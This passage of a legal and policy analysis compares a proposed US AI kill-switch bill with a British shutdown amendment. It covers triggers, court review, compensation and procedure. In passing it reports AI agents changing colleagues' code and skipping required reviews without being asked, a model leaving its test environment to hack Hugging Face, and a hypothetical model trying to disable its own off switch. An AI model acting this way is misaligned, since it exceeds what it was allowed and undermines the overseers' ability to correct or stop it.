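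Only the second kind requires harm, and the fourth is very broad. Jack Miller of HelmGuard wrote in *Cyber security* that his company's AI agents had changed colleagues' code and skipped required reviews without anyone asking them to. If a covered model did that, officials could argue that it had altered "operational rules" without permission, which is one of the bill's examples of lost control. The secretary might therefore find incidents at large developers fairly often.

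The secretary's duty to act proportionately is the main protection against overreaction. The secretary's options range from suspending a single account to shutting the model down completely. American judges seldom apply proportionality as a general test, but here the statute would require it. They could rule, for example, that a skipped code review did not justify shutting a model down for everyone.

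A company that receives an order on a Monday has until Wednesday to petition the secretary. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the petition fails. The order stays in force while the petition is pending. That rule applies only to the petition to the secretary, so the D.C. Circuit would keep its ordinary power to grant a stay. The bill does not require the company to wait for the secretary's answer before going to court. The bill gives this right of review only to the company under the order, so a customer such as Legion would need another way to challenge it.

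Few companies would defy an order while they sued, because at the maximum fine, a developer earning $500 million a year from its model would owe that much after 25 days.

The bill does not say what standard the court should apply. This is the easiest gap to fill, because the APA supplies a standard unless Congress excludes it. Judges would ask whether the secretary's finding was arbitrary and would decide for themselves what "covered incident" means. Anthropic could not have counted on that much review under export control law in June 2026. Explicit wording in the statute would also defeat most arguments under the major questions doctrine.

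The bill's other gaps matter more. It has no procedure for secret evidence, although the secretary must consult the head of national intelligence. It offers no compensation, which leaves the developer with a takings claim that it would probably lose. An order has no end date, and after the first 48 hours, a developer that has fixed the fault has no formal way to ask the secretary to lift the order.

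### The British amendment

NC12 would only allow ministers to create a shutdown power by regulation. The minister using that power would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important network had been compromised, that an AI system had contributed, and that this had created a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one with a "reasonable likelihood" of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. A British court today would treat "reasonable grounds" as an objective test and ask what evidence the minister had, as Lord Atkin wanted in *Liversidge*.

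The High Court clause looks generous because judges could confirm, vary or cancel requirements, add new ones and order compensation. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* described the clause as a way for data centres to challenge a decision to shut them down.

NC12 would require data centres to install shutdown equipment and hold emergency exercises, and would make it an offence not to comply. If the minister reasonably believed that someone had committed this offence or was about to, officials could close the premises or turn systems off. The High Court clause applies only to these enforcement powers. A data centre that had made every preparation and then received a shutdown direction would have only ordinary judicial review, which seldom leads to compensation. A compliant company would therefore have a weaker remedy than one suspected of an offence,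 which looks like a drafting accident.

The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a revised version proposed in the House of Lords by Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat. The revision put duties on AI companies as well as data centres and added prison terms of up to two years. But the new subsection on sentencing changed the numbering, so the duty to tell a company about its right to go to court now referred to that subsection by mistake. Judges can correct an obvious slip of this kind, but the correction would still leave the shutdown direction outside the clause.

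### What became of them

The House of Commons never voted on NC12. On 16 June, MPs rejected three other proposals and passed the Bill (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The government rejected the Lords version on 11 September. A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*, 2026).

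Ministers proposed their own, milder clause on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen. Miller says it lets the government gather information after a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When asked in the Commons for an example, the minister said he might have to write back with one. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the Lords were due to consider the Bill again on 7 December.

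The American bill was still at a very early stage in September, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress enacts it first.

### A dangerous model that has harmed nobody

Suppose independent evaluators find that a model sold to the public can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, but nobody is known to have used it that way.

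The homeland security secretary could not order a shutdown under the American bill because no covered incident has occurred. The evaluators' findings come from structured testing, which the definition of a covered incident excludes. This would be true even if the model had tried to disable its own off switch during the test. The bill mentions a "credible risk" only as one of the things the secretary must consider when writing rules about shutdown equipment.

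Some supporters have described a wider power. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said in Lieu's announcement that the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The announcement also presents the bill as an answer to the problems behind the Fable shutdown, but the June order would probably not have met the bill's trigger, because the known evidence against Fable was a tester's demonstration. Whether the announcement's other example, the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face, would meet the trigger is arguable, because the model began in a test and then left the controlled environment.

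NC12 would not cover the pathogen model either, because the model has compromised no network. Even after someone used it to start an outbreak, the power might not apply, because the definition begins with an attack on or failure of computer systems. For superintelligent AI, the text only requires ministers to report to Parliament, although ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said the amendment would also help if someone were developing such a system in Britain.

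If the evaluators were worried about hacking instead, a British minister might find a power already in the Bill more useful. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026), a minister explained that the government could require a regulated organisation to take any "necessary and proportionate" action in response to the threat of a compromise. The government could use this power before any incident occurred, but only on organisations the Bill regulates. Lord Clement-Jones proposed a more direct power in a separate amendment, which would let Britain's AI Security Institute suspend a frontier model that failed its safety standards if the model's abilities posed a "material risk" to essential services.

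American officials who could not use the Kill Switch Act would probably return to export controls, because the bill does not expressly replace them. The developer could cite *Youngstown* and argue that the government was avoiding the conditions Congress had set for a shutdown. Its case would be weaker than the one the steel companies had in *Youngstown*, since the export control law is also an act of Congress. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill on whether older powers still apply.

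### When officials may act

Courts can verify an incident more easily than a forecast, and an official who dislikes a company will find an incident harder to invent. But waiting for an incident is risky because the first one may be the catastrophe. An engineered pathogen that has killed ten people could go on to kill a great many more.

Amodei's proposed blocking power would let the government act earlier, once outside assessors found a model's risks unacceptable. Using outside assessors would make it harder for officials to target a critic, as long as officials could not pick the assessors for each case. A court would have little basis for reviewing a finding that risks were "unacceptable" unless the statute or published rules set thresholds for acceptable risk. Amodei's company, Anthropic, can also afford such assessments more easily than a new competitor can.

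Some critics oppose a shutdown power in any form. An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, so shutting them all down would do more damage than the incident. He would revoke the faulty system's access and leave the rest running. This is a good objection to closing a whole data centre, which may also serve a hospital. NC12 does not require the minister to consider this. The objection is weaker against the American bill, which allows officials to suspend one account.

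Another objection is that developers may withhold their models from a country that can switch them off. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, makes a similar complaint about the government's October clause. She cites research finding that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU.

A graduated trigger would partly address each concern. A failed test could justify a short, narrow restriction, such as blocking biology questions from unidentified users. A complete shutdown would require an incident or proof that narrower limits had not worked.

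### Getting to court in time

Neither text requires a judge's approval in advance. That is sensible when a model is already attacking a hospital network, but it means the company must sue while its product is off the market. The American bill sets deadlines for the company and the secretary but none for the court. In the Pentagon case, the D.C. Circuit ruled on the supply chain label 170 days after refusing to suspend it.

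American surveillance law offers a better model. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent immediately, but must apply to a special court within seven days. A shutdown order could likewise lapse after a week unless a court extended it. The government would then have to present its evidence even if the company did not sue. The time limit would be a weak check if officials could renew the order themselves, as presidents do every year with declared emergencies.

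A judge with only a week may accept the government's account, and the surveillance court has approved nearly all the applications it has received. But a developer, unlike the target of a wiretap, would be there to object. The statute could also raise the standard over time, requiring only reasonable grounds for the first extension but proof that the danger is more likely than not for a longer one.

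### Secret tests and compensation

The High Court can already hold closed hearings with security-cleared lawyers. Congress could add a similar procedure, or let a developer's security-cleared engineers examine the government's tests. Officials would object that a company that knows the test questions can train its model to pass without removing the danger. A judge could address this by disclosing the results and method but withholding some of the questions.

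Publicity is a further check, and NC12 is stricter about it than the rest of the Bill. NC12 makes no exception for secrets in its report to Parliament, whereas ministers have said they will normally lay directions under the Bill's existing powers before Parliament, but not where national security prevents it (TheyWorkForYou, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

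Compensation is the hardest choice, because officials who fear having to pay billions may hesitate when the danger is real. A statute could limit that risk by allowing compensation only when a court finds that the trigger was not met. Compensation would also make it harder for a government to avoid a ruling by withdrawing its order, since a claim for money survives the withdrawal. A right to recover its losses would have given Legion a reason to continue its suit after it got Fable back.
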